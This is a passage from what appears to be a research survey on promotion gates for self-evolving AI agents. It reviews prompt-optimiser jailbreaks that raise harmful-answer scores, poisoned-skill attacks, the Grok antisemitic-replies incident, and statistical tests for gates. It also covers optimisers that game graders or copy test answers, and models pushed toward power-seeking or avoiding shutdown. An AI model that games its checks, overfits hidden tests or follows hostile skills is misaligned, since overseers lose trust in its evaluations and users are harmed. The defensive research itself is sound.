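The optimisers trained on 150 harmful questions from two public collections. They started from a one-line prompt telling the model always to answer the question. GPT-5.1 acted as the judge, with 0 for a clear refusal and 1 for detailed, usable help with serious harm. These are the mean scores:

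| System prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen 3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed starting prompt | 0.046 | 0.215 | 0.090 | 0.645 |
| After MIPROv2 | 0.103 | 0.581 | 0.746 | 0.704 |
| After GEPA | 0.236 | 0.469 | 0.477 | 0.734 |
| After SIMBA | 0.347 | 0.623 | 0.792 | 0.774 |

The score rose in all 12 comparisons. Claude's rose about 7.5-fold with SIMBA, which had at most four optimisation steps. Gemini's rose least, partly because it started high. The researchers describe a consistent ranking of SIMBA first, GEPA second and MIPROv2 third, but MIPROv2 beat GEPA on the two open models. They also ran GEPA on its light setting and MIPROv2 on its medium one, so the table doesn't reliably show which optimiser is more dangerous.

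A mean danger score of 0.347 could come from a third of the answers being fully dangerous and the rest clean, or from every answer being borderline. Those are very different situations for a developer, and the score doesn't distinguish between them, so it can't be read as a 35% attack success rate. The score also rates only text. The models had no tools, so the experiment didn't test actions such as making a payment or leaking a file.

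GPT-5.1 both guided the search and scored the result, so the optimisers may also have exploited its errors. Nasr and colleagues warn about this risk, having seen adversarial text mislead automated raters. Shamsi and colleagues reviewed 25 answers by hand and agreed with the scores, but even complete agreement on 25 answers can't rule out an error rate of 10%.

The bigger limitation for a promotion gate is that the search rewrote the system prompt, which a gate holds fixed and an outsider normally can't change. The experiment tested four models and no candidates awaiting promotion. Its design is closer to the doctored-score attacks on TextGrad than to a gate. It does show that a model can appear almost free of problems under one fixed prompt even when a few automated edits to that prompt would make the model behave much worse. This is a good reason to test each new prompt separately instead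 of relying on the model's general reputation.

A developer could reverse the method by keeping the candidate fixed and having GEPA write the customer's side of the conversation. It is unknown whether that would make evolved agents safer, because neither these studies nor the earlier ones on evolved skills compare the same agent evolved with and without an adversarial search at promotion. The argument for the gate therefore combines two separate findings, that automatic evolution can make agents less safe and that strong search exposes failures that fixed tests miss.

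A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers would evolve two copies of an agent on the same tasks, with the same number of proposed changes. Changes to one copy would have to pass a regression suite, while changes to the other would have to pass the same suite and an adversarial search. The researchers would then test both copies with a separate attacker that hadn't been used on either, and count the ordinary tasks each could still complete.

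### When the danger is in the skill

In all the attacks above, someone writes a hostile message or plants hostile text for the agent to find. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents whose users make harmless requests but whose skills steer them toward unsafe behaviour. It builds 155 cases from 47 ordinary tasks, such as checking citations, by altering the skill or the files around it, including helper scripts, reference documents and saved memories. After each run, a short program written for that case checks for one kind of unsafe behaviour, such as private content in the finished document or a false entry in the agent's memory.

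These are results for six of the nine combinations of agent and model:

| Agent | Model | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini-3-Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |

The software around a model can affect how often it fails. GLM-5.1 failed half the cases in Codex and a third in Claude Code, although MiniMax-M2.7 failed about equally often in both. A developer therefore can't infer a candidate's safety from the model's score in someone else's agent.

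The agents were easiest to mislead with plausible text. Attacks that used misleading examples, summaries or references succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for attacks that tampered with the programs and tools the agent runs. Scanners are best at detecting suspicious code, which these agents already handled better than misleading text.

A regression suite that scores only task completion would have passed some of these runs, because they completed the task perfectly while also taking the unsafe action. The suite might still have registered a decline, since in a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 fully completed 50% of tasks with clean files and 31.7% with altered ones.

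A search limited to user messages would probably have missed most of these failures, because any ordinary request that loads the skill can trigger them and clever wording makes no difference. An attacker model playing a dishonest customer might hide the fault, because the agent could refuse the request before opening the skill. If the agent did open the skill and misbehave, the judge might check only whether the customer got his money, and record a pass.

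So besides plain requests, the gate needs the complete skill with all its files, and an attacker that can write in documents, tool results and saved memory. Where the attacker can write matters more here than whether it adapts its attacks. SkillSafetyBench is a fixed set of cases, and it found failures in between a sixth and a half of them. That is a reason to add a better regression suite, or a watched sandbox with well-chosen tasks, alongside adversarial search.

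Jin and colleagues also tried two defences on the subset of 60 cases. A written policy on what the agent should trust reduced attack success in Codex, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In Claude Code, rules against risky tool calls blocked several of them but did not lower the overall attack success rate. The second result suggests that hard limits may not make behavioural tests unnecessary, though these were lightweight rules rather than a sealed container.

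The researchers planted every danger on purpose, and the skills didn't evolve; they leave skills that change over time to later work. Some of the checking programs may also be imperfect, since two judge models rated, on average, about 91% of them as checking for the right thing. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents will follow a bad skill during honest work, but it doesn't measure how often evolution produces one.

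### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users' posts on X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, in some cases without any prompting. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before had brought a set of old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI took the bot offline.

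xAI traced the behaviour to three passages by removing instructions and running further experiments. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending the politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in its answer. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". A careful reviewer might question the first, but the other two read like ordinary style advice. In a thread of extremist posts, they effectively told Grok to join in. According to xAI, they led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its core values and to reinforce leanings users had already shown, including hate speech.

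People wrote those lines, so the case is no evidence about how often optimisers produce something similar. But an optimiser that scored replies by how many users responded could easily add a line about matching the tone of the conversation.

A scanner would have found nothing in the three passages, and monitoring a sandbox would have shown no stolen files. On a regression suite of everyday posts, the answers might have been livelier and scored as an improvement. A search in which the attacker could write the earlier posts in a thread would have had a good chance of finding the fault. A fixed suite with a dozen hostile threads would have had a good chance too, since hostility on X is easy to anticipate.

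xAI did have tests. In the company's statement, as reposted on a site called *groks instructies*, it says that it evaluates performance and behaviour before it releases changes to Grok. Either those tests contained no threads like the ones that caused the trouble, or this change never went through them. The second is quite possible, because the old instructions came in through other code and not through a new version of the model. A gate that runs only when somebody edits the prompt file would have the same hole. It should run again whenever any part of the software changes the instructions that the model receives.

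## What a passed gate proves

A candidate passes the gate when a search of fixed size finds no more failures than the rule allows. How much a developer can conclude from a pass depends on the number of trials, where they came from, and how many other candidates have already been tested.

### A clean log

An agent with a true failure rate of r has a (1 − r)^n chance of passing all of n independent trials. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 failures a day at 10,000 similar uses a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

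Only independent trials count towards n. The refund gate made 20 attempts in each of 200 scenarios, but attempts within a scenario aren't independent, so n is 200, not 4,000. If every attempt had failed, the bound would be 3/200, or 1.5% of scenarios.

The bound also applies only to "similar" uses, and attack trials aren't a random sample of use. The developers chose the scenarios, and an attacker model wrote the inputs to find weak points. Most real customers are honest, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be far below 1%. But a fraudster may know a trick that the attacker model never tries, and that trick might work every time. A clean log therefore bounds the failure rate only for new scenarios from the same source, searched by the same attacker on the same budget. To bound the rate of everyday failures, a developer also has to test a random sample of everyday requests.

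A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a shop locked an account after five refused refunds, that chance would fall to about 5% per account.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A single failed attempt doesn't distinguish an attack that never works from one that works 3% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and these turn out to grow in a fairly regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only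 one query in n reaches. Then, for large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−c)

where the researchers fit the constants C and c to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The negative natural log of the probability has then fallen by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter with each further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 should cause a failure about 0.6% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. If the test had run each query only once, it would probably have recorded no failures.

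Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models from 2024, with queries that asked for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, which could lead a gate to pass something it should block. For a shop, a factor of ten could be the difference between 10 wrongful refunds a day and 100.

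Another of their experiments is closer to prompt evolution. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and forecast how strongly the worst prompt would push Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards choosing options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and by 14 points on questions where no tested prompt had pushed the model past 50%. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. The questions were multiple choice, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent with tools would act.

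The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt to the model, but real fraudsters do. The method takes little compute mainly when the tester can read the probability of a particular harmful sentence directly from the model. A wrongful payment may come after many steps, so the tester has to run the whole agent repeatedly.

A gate can still apply the idea on a small scale by repeating the attacks that came closest to working. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time, 100 runs have about a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

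### Detecting a small loss

A gate that compares two versions needs more trials than many developers would expect. To tell a failure rate r₁ from a higher rate r₂, the number of independent trials per version is roughly

n = 6.18 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₂ − r₁)²

The constant 6.18 comes from setting the test to wrongly block an equally safe candidate 5% of the time and to catch a worse one 80% of the time. For failure rates of 2% and 4%, n is about 900. For 2% and 3%, it is about 3,000.

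Running both versions on the same scenarios helps, as it did in the refund test. In the best case for detection, the candidate fails wherever the incumbent does and also in another 2% of scenarios. With no failures fixed, a sign test needs at least five new ones to reach a p-value below 0.05. The chance of finding that many is about 80% with 340 scenarios, but only about 37% with the shop's 200. So even with a perfect judge, the gate would miss a doubling of the failure rate more often than it caught one.

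### Twenty candidates

The calculations so far cover a single candidate, but an optimiser may submit one every day. If each unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe candidates passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. To keep that chance at 5%, the gate would have to let through only about one unsafe candidate in 390.

Many self-improving agents follow a much looser rule and keep any change that raises the score on a small test set. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) calls this greedy acceptance and compares it to a researcher testing many hypotheses on one dataset and keeping whatever looks significant. Each comparison is noisy, so some useless changes score higher by luck. The optimiser then builds on them and tests more changes on the same questions.

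PACE replaces the rule with a betting game. Like the sign test, it counts only the tasks on which the candidate and the incumbent differ. The balance starts at 1, and each of these tasks is a bet of half the current balance on the candidate. If the candidate succeeds where the incumbent fails, the balance grows by half; in the opposite case, it halves. PACE promotes the candidate once the balance reaches 20.

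Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5^8 is 25.6. Suppose the candidate instead wins twice, loses once and then keeps winning:

| Result | Win | Win | Loss | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.8 | 19.2 | 28.8 |

The one loss means that the candidate needs ten wins instead of eight.

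If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair at best, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. This holds however often the developer checks the stake, so statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. An ordinary test loses its guarantee if the developer keeps checking and stops at the first good result.

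ZayxShawn tested the PACE rule on small Qwen2.5 models that revised their own prompts, using 40 questions to decide whether to accept changes and another 120 to audit those decisions. An accepted change counted as false if the audit showed no improvement. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction that the optimiser could remove. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false, while PACE made only the one real improvement. When the agent's answers varied randomly and no large improvement was available, greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 changes per run on the maths task. Of these, 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one change per run.

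These results are good evidence against greedy acceptance but weaker evidence for the betting game. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did just as well when there was a large improvement, and almost as well when there wasn't. The models were also small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests measured accuracy on maths and science questions.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate, not the whole run, as ZayxShawn acknowledges. Over 20 useless candidates, the chance of at least one false commit could still be about 64%. The proof also doesn't cover how the optimiser learns from repeated use of the same 40 questions, which ZayxShawn treats as something to check by experiment.

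### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the entire run. The name comes from a theoretical design of 2003, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Their version accepts statistical evidence instead of proof. The developer chooses a total error budget δ, and the k-th test may use

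α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares add up to δ however long the run continues. The chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is at most the sum of the chances at each test, and so at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, but each must remain valid given all the information the optimiser already has, and the software must set aside each test's share before it reads the results. Failed and interrupted tests use up their shares too.

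Later candidates therefore face a harder test. With a total budget of 5% and PACE's bets, the requirements would be:

| Test | Allowed chance of error | Stake needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 40 | 10 |
| 5th | 0.17% | 600 | 16 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 2,200 | 19 |
| 20th | 0.012% | 8,400 | 23 |

A stricter error level causes the gate to miss more improvements. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a modestly better candidate had a 29% chance of passing at a 5% error level, but less than a 5% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test, with the same limit on trials.

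In 2,000 simulated runs, software repeatedly adjusted a numerical method. When it kept any change that looked better on eight trials, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, no run did, though the true rate could still be as high as 0.19%, and the budget required about 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change also produced no errors and needed slightly fewer evaluations. In a second set of simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all of that reduction came from accepting fewer changes that had no effect, and the runs with a budget ended with lower scores. The budget's advantage is therefore its guarantee over a long run, which matters more when a false pass would do more harm.

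The guarantee applies to an average score, and Wu and colleagues warn that it doesn't limit catastrophic losses. For example, a refund prompt could raise the average score while making a very large wrongful payment more likely.

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applies an error budget to an agent that edits its own instructions and step limits. Sengupta, who works at JPMorgan Chase, adds a penalty because a new version may change the conditions under which it is judged. The gate admits an edit if

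L − ε × W ≥ −t

where L is a cautious lower estimate of the gain in reward, W measures how far the edit shifts the distribution of rewards, ε is the assumed strength of the effect, and t is a small tolerated loss. The individual statistical tools have published proofs. Sengupta nevertheless describes the combination as one "we do not prove safe", because the optimiser may learn to exploit whatever slack the tests leave, and because nobody can reliably measure ε while the system runs.

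The experiments provide almost no evidence about the gate. Sengupta switched it off in the full system because it took too long, and in the separate run that tested it on 52 software problems, it accepted no edits. The agent in that run therefore kept its original configuration throughout. It solved 36 problems, whereas a control run with the same configuration solved 29 and the full system solved 34. Comparing single runs can therefore be badly misleading, even when the score is a simple count of solved problems.

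### Better, or not much worse

All these methods test whether a candidate is better at its task. The refund candidate from the first section would probably have failed them, since it completed only three more conversations than the incumbent. Three wins and no losses would bring PACE's stake to 3.4. But if the optimiser had scored it on 500 conversations, with 30 wins and no losses, the candidate would have passed easily even though it still lacked an identity check.

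Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, pay more attention to what a change breaks. They studied SkillOpt's acceptance rule. On one benchmark, the accepted edits broke 42.8% of the tasks that the skill had already solved, because new successes elsewhere hid the losses in the average score. SAGE counts each loss as λ times as important as a win, with λ at least 1. The test then asks whether the candidate's share of wins, among tasks where the two versions differ, is reliably above

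λ / (1 + λ)

Eight wins and no losses pass at the 5% level if λ is 2, since (2/3)^8 is about 0.04, but not if λ is 3, since (3/4)^8 is about 0.10. SAGE can also cap the share of solved tasks that an edit may break. In tests with four recent models on five benchmarks, SAGE broke fewer solved tasks than the original rule in 19 of 20 combinations and had a higher final score in all 20.

With impostors in the test set, this would help to protect the identity check, but enough quick refunds could still outweigh a few impostors who got through. A safety gate needs a separate test. Let U be the average task score and r the failure rate under attack, with c for the candidate and i for the incumbent. A test for improvement starts from the first hypothesis below and promotes the candidate only if the evidence rejects it in favour of the second:

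H₀: U_c ≤ U_i  (the candidate is no better)
H₁: U_c > U_i  (the candidate is better)

A safety gate should use

H₀: r_c − r_i ≥ d  (the candidate is worse by the margin d or more)
H₁: r_c − r_i < d  (any loss of safety is smaller than d)

Statisticians call the second kind a non-inferiority test. The developer chooses d in advance as the largest loss of safety the shop will tolerate from one promotion. Sengupta's rule has a similar tolerance, t, but applies it to task reward.

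The sign test from the earlier refund example, by contrast, blocks the candidate only if there is good evidence that it is less safe than the incumbent. A test with few scenarios rarely provides such evidence. If the shop tested only 20 scenarios and the candidate failed four that the incumbent withstood, the p-value would be 1/16 and the candidate would pass.

A non-inferiority test removes the incentive to run fewer scenarios. Suppose d is 2 percentage points. If a candidate has no new failures in 20 scenarios, the upper bound on its rate of new failures is still about 15%, so the gate blocks it. With no new failures in 200 scenarios, the upper bound is 1.5% and the candidate passes. The candidate that caused slow decline in the earlier example passed the sign test with three new failures in 200 scenarios and none fixed. Its upper bound is about 3.9%, so the non-inferiority test blocks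 it.

The test still allows gradual losses, because each promotion may use up part of the margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), whom Wu and colleagues cite, call this bio-creep in their work on updates to medical software. Here too, the developers should measure the loss against a fixed older version.

It also helps to prevent gains in usefulness from offsetting losses in safety. *ETA* (2026), which describes robots that learn new skills from experience, treats any safety regression as a reason to reject an update. The model proposing the update can't rewrite the tools, controllers or safety rules. Rejecting every regression suits failures that a program can detect with certainty, though random variation could make the gate reject a good update, and a short test could miss a bad one.

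### When the optimiser learns the gate

The 88% figure is based on a constant 10% chance that an unsafe candidate passes. That chance is likely to rise if the optimiser can read the gate's results.

Suppose the gate blocks a refund prompt and returns the conversations in which it failed. In one, an impostor said he was calling from a hospital. The optimiser adds a rule to check the identity of anyone who mentions a hospital, and the next candidate withstands that attack. After ten rounds, the prompt contains ten such rules and passes, although an impostor who claims to be at an airport still gets a refund. The score rewarded these narrow rules. A good optimiser might instead restore the identity check for every refund request, but both prompts would pass a gate that replays the same attacks.

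Fresh attacks would expose the narrow rules, because a new search against the latest prompt is likely to try other stories. But an attacker model tends to repeat certain patterns, and if the optimiser receives its attacks every day, the prompt can adapt to those patterns too. Replacing the attacker model from time to time, or having people write some of the attacks, should make this harder. Fresh data is often unavailable for PACE-style tests of ordinary tasks, since someone has to supply the correct answers. A safety gate can get new attacks more easily, because software can write them and, for outcomes such as wrongful payments, check the results.

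Held-out scenarios are useful only while they stay hidden. In the experiment that restored a Gemma model's refusals, Skye and Eam let the AI agent test candidates repeatedly on 338 questions and used another 337 only after it had chosen a final candidate. The second set revealed the excessive refusals that the first had missed. If the agent had used that result to fix the problem, the hidden questions would have become part of its development set, and the developers would have needed new hidden ones.

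Both sets came from the same two public collections, so they could show whether the agent had adapted to particular questions but were less suited to showing whether it had adapted to a style of question. Skye and Eam recommend testing on families of scenarios the agent has never seen. For the shop, this could mean letting the optimiser learn from scenarios about impostors and planted receipts, and keeping every scenario about leaked addresses for the gate.

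**Pass-or-fail feedback** limits how much the optimiser can learn. Suppose it submits up to 20 candidates to the same hidden scenarios and stops at the first pass. Every earlier result is a fail, so even the twentieth candidate can't depend on what the scenarios contain. If each unsafe candidate has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that any of the 20 passes is at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%, even though they all face the same scenarios. This limit would no longer hold if the gate returned scores or transcripts, because the optimiser could use them to fit the next candidate to the hidden scenarios.

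Giving the optimiser only pass/fail verdicts makes genuine repairs harder. Developers can still work from the transcripts, but if details of an attack reach the optimiser, that attack should move to the regression suite and a new one should replace it in the gate.

Google's workflow uses **a separate grader**. Melnyk and Dai insist that whatever proposes a fix never grades it, because an optimiser that grades its own work learns to game the measure. This rule is sensible and easy to copy, but the coding agent reads the grader's explanations of its verdicts before proposing the next fix, so it can still learn what the grader rewards.

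In the travel example, the coding agent also wrote the measure of ignored changes, chose a failure threshold of 20% and planned the test conversations. The developer approved the plan before it ran. This is an efficient way to find and fix a fault, but someone other than the optimiser should also decide what the test contains when it serves as a safety gate.

**Leakage checks** look for test answers in the candidate. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate gate agent to read each proposed edit to an agent's prompts, skills, tools and code. A language model scores from 0 to 1 how much the edit copies questions and answers from failed training tasks, and the gate rejects any edit that scores above 0.8. It also rejects edits that add more than five worked examples to a file, since these can serve as a disguised answer key.

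The full system reached 86.9% accuracy on a set of questions about telecom networks, compared with 80.1% without the leakage and example checks. This suggests that agents take such shortcuts and that blocking them improves performance on new questions. However, the comparison covers only one model and one dataset, and it doesn't separate the effects of the two checks.

A similar check would catch a refund prompt that copied an impostor's hospital story from the gate's tests. It might miss a broader rule about people who claim to be in a hurry, which copies nothing but is still weaker than an identity check.

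When Jiang and colleagues' gate agent rejects an edit, it also returns the reason, and the optimiser gets up to three revisions. This does little harm for a public rule such as "don't copy the answers", because the rule is useful for the optimiser to learn. The same feedback about a hidden attack would reveal the attack. Their second gate then tests performance and allows accuracy on each of the last two batches to fall by 2.5 points, or one question in a batch of 40. That tolerance may be reasonable for questions about networks, but in a safety test the one missed question could be the one involving the impostor.

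All of these remedies fail if the agent can change the gate. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of used error budget in a protected layer that no candidate may rewrite. They also warn that a restart mustn't silently reset the count of tests. Developers of an agent that can edit its own files, such as Hermes, should keep the gate's code, hidden scenarios and submission count on a system the agent can't write to, and should also prevent it from reading the scenarios.

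## Failures that appear only after promotion

Even if the optimiser can't read or alter the gate, a pass applies only to the agent with the skills, model, tools and data it had when tested. All of these can change while the promoted skill stays in the library. A later skill may conflict with it, or the agent may load it for a task that no test scenario covered or copy its faults into new skills.

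### Skills that conflict

Suppose the refund assistant learns two skills. With the lookup skill, it finds an order by email address when a customer has lost the order number, and reads the number out. With the identity skill, it accepts an order number as proof of identity. The lookup skill is harmless if the identity check requires something else, such as a password, and the identity skill is harmless if the assistant never reveals order numbers. With both in the library, an impostor who knows only a customer's email address can get the order number from the assistant and then use it as proof of identity.

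Shang and colleagues, whose Tencent gate checks skills before promotion, define such conflicts in terms of task success. For a given task, let R(M) be the agent's success rate with library M. The gain from adding a set of skills A is

g(A) = R(M ∪ A) − R(M)

Skills a and b conflict if

g({a}) ≥ 0 and g({b}) ≥ 0, but g({a, b}) < 0

For safety, R would be the share of attacks that the agent withstands.

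A gate that tests each candidate with the current library could catch the order-number fault if the shop had already promoted one of the two skills. It would miss the fault if the developers tested each skill separately against last week's library and then promoted both together, or if no scenario led the assistant to load both. Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical, since a library of 179 skills contains 15,931 pairs, and some conflicts may arise only when three skills are combined.

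*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common risky pairs of skills are in ClawHub, a public registry. The researchers used a scanner that looked for capabilities such as reading files or sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed individually, but the scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs those 651 could form, for example because one skill could read files and the other could send them out. From a manual check of 200 sampled warnings, the researchers estimated that about 18% of all warnings were justified. They project that about 4% of pairs are risky, though this figure rests on a further assumption.

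An agent that has a capability won't necessarily use it. When the researchers kept a harmful request the same and varied the installed skills, the agent complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials. It apparently already had the tools it needed. A capability scan would also miss the order-number fault, because neither skill gives the assistant a new tool. Testing the agent's behaviour with the whole library installed could find that fault.

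According to *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), attackers can also divide harm among skills that each pass review.

### Five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2

The Tencent experiment shows what can happen when skills accumulate without a joint check. Shang and colleagues tested an agent on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of difficult command-line tasks whose results are checked by a program. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 50 tasks three times each and wrote new skills based on its attempts. One version of the agent kept every skill, while the other kept only those that passed the gate, which tests each skill alone and then tests the survivors together.

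| Round | Skills, no gate | Success, no gate | Skills, with gate | Success, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent succeeded 46% of the time. By round 5, the version without a gate had lost most of its gains over that baseline, while the gated version was still improving and had about a fifth as many skills.

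The researchers also removed parts of the gate one at a time. Without the joint check, the agent ended with 58 skills and a success rate of 64%, a loss of 8 points. Removing the test of each skill on held-out tasks lowered the success rate by 10 points, while removing the language model's review of the text lowered it by 4 and removing the format check lowered it by 2. These results support testing how skills behave as well as reading their files.

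Shang and colleagues regard the 8-point loss as their clearest evidence of conflicts between skills. But the joint check keeps a skill only if it improves the result, so it removes useless skills as well as conflicting ones. Some of the loss could come from having 21 more skills in the agent's prompt rather than from conflicts between them.

The results are also noisy. The 95% confidence bands are about 30 points wide and overlap at intermediate rounds. A simple two-sided test that treats the 50 tasks as independent samples gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the final difference between 50% and 72%, and about 0.2 for the fall from 62% to 50%, so the fall could be chance. The researchers argue that 50 tasks couldn't produce such different curves by chance, but repeating the whole five-round process would be more convincing.

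The scores in the table come from the same 50 tasks that produced the skills. On 25 fresh tasks, the gated library raised success from 32% to 44% (from 8 tasks to 11), but Shang and colleagues report no score for the ungated library on those tasks. On 200 simpler command-line tasks from another benchmark, the gated library scored 69.0%, the ungated library 65.5%, and the hand-written skills 57.5%. Ungated learning therefore still helped on the simpler tasks, and the gate's advantage was much smaller than in the table.

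The gate used only 14 held-out tasks, the same ones for every batch of candidates, so a skill that harms the agent only on other kinds of task can pass. The experiment is good evidence that testing skills together can make an agent more useful, but it included no attacker and didn't count harmful actions, so it doesn't show that the gated agent was safer.

### Deleting the culprits

Shang and colleagues then tried to repair the ungated library, where success had fallen by 12.3 points since round 3. Deleting the eight skills they identified as the source of the decline recovered 1.7 points. Deleting those skills and all their descendants recovered 6.7 points, which still left success 5.6 points below its round 3 level.

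In one case, a faulty skill for resolving Git conflicts had led to two more skills in the next round. Both remained after the original skill was deleted, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

These figures are noisy too, since 1.7 points is fewer than three of the 150 attempts in each round. The researchers conclude that the damage is built into the library and that no later repair can restore the earlier performance. But they may have missed some faulty skills, or the library may have become too large for the agent to use well.

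The experiment did not test one simple repair, restoring the complete library from round 3. The agent had scored 62% with that library and the model's weights never changed, so restoring it should recover the loss, apart from random variation, but would discard 74 later skills. The gated agent still ended 10 points above that score, so the gate did better than returning to the best round would. The claim that rollback can't work applies only to deleting selected skills.

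*SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn over many tasks, also reports that incorrect early skills can keep lowering performance on later tasks. A skill can also deteriorate when it starts out sound. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote expert skills with no scores to guide them. The average pass rate fell by 10.9 points after five rounds and by 14.6 after thirty. The last 25 rounds therefore lowered it by an average of only about 0.15 points per round, too little for a comparison with the previous version to detect. AutoSkill's merges resemble this process because a model combines skills without testing the result on tasks.

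A safety fault could spread in the same way. If the refund assistant learns to accept an order number as proof of identity, it may copy that rule into later skills for exchanges and address changes. Deleting the original skill would leave these copies in place. The Tencent experiment didn't measure this kind of spread, but it is likely enough to plan for.

Restoring a complete snapshot of the library from before the fault removes every copy of the faulty rule at once, but someone has to know which snapshots are clean. If the rule went unnoticed for three months, all the recent snapshots contain it, and the last clean one lacks three months of useful skills. The rule may also survive outside the library, in the agent's memory, in documents it wrote or in another agent's skills. If the old conversations are still available for learning, the agent can learn the rule again.

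Restoring the library also can't bring back money the assistant has already paid out, or take back a customer's address that it has given to a stranger. This is the best argument for a gate before promotion, and it holds even if rollback works perfectly. Poor performance is easier to recover from, because an agent can often retry a failed task.

Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attempt is enough to prove that an attack works, whereas proving recovery requires checking every place where the fault might return. They also found little evidence on repairing descendants or on testing agents after learning resumes.

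### New models and tools

An unedited skill can become unsafe when developers replace the model. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments with skills from ClawHub, three Claude models received the same skills and a harmful request. Haiku 4.5 began the harmful sequence in all 39 trials and completed it in 36. Opus 4.7 stopped after the first step, and Sonnet 4.6 refused outright. Passing a test with one model is therefore weak evidence that a skill is safe with another, even one from the same company.

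The usefulness of a skill depends on the model too. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) compares success with a skill to success with a matched control that lacks the skill's specific guidance. Model updates changed the difference between the two even though the skills' text stayed the same, so a skill that helped an old model may hinder its replacement.

*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It examines real revisions by maintainers of coding-agent skills and finds that older and newer generations of models gained about equally from them. Maintainers rarely recorded a model-related reason for a revision. Good edits may therefore carry over well between models on average. But a safety test needs to catch the exceptions, and the study measured whether agents took required actions and finished their work correctly, not whether they resisted attacks.

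Tools can change as well. Suppose the shop's payment tool always returned money to the original card, and a new version lets the assistant choose the account. A skill with the instruction "send the refund as the customer prefers" then becomes dangerous. Because nobody has edited the skill, a gate that runs only on new candidates won't retest it.

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) describes a similar problem for skills attached to software projects, which "go stale in silence" when the software changes. Most studies test skills in a fixed version of their environment, so good results don't show that a skill will still work after the next release. If an agent has access to payments or private data, its whole skill library should therefore be retested whenever it gets a new model or tool. The evidence doesn't show how often such a test would find serious problems.

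### Harms that nobody listed

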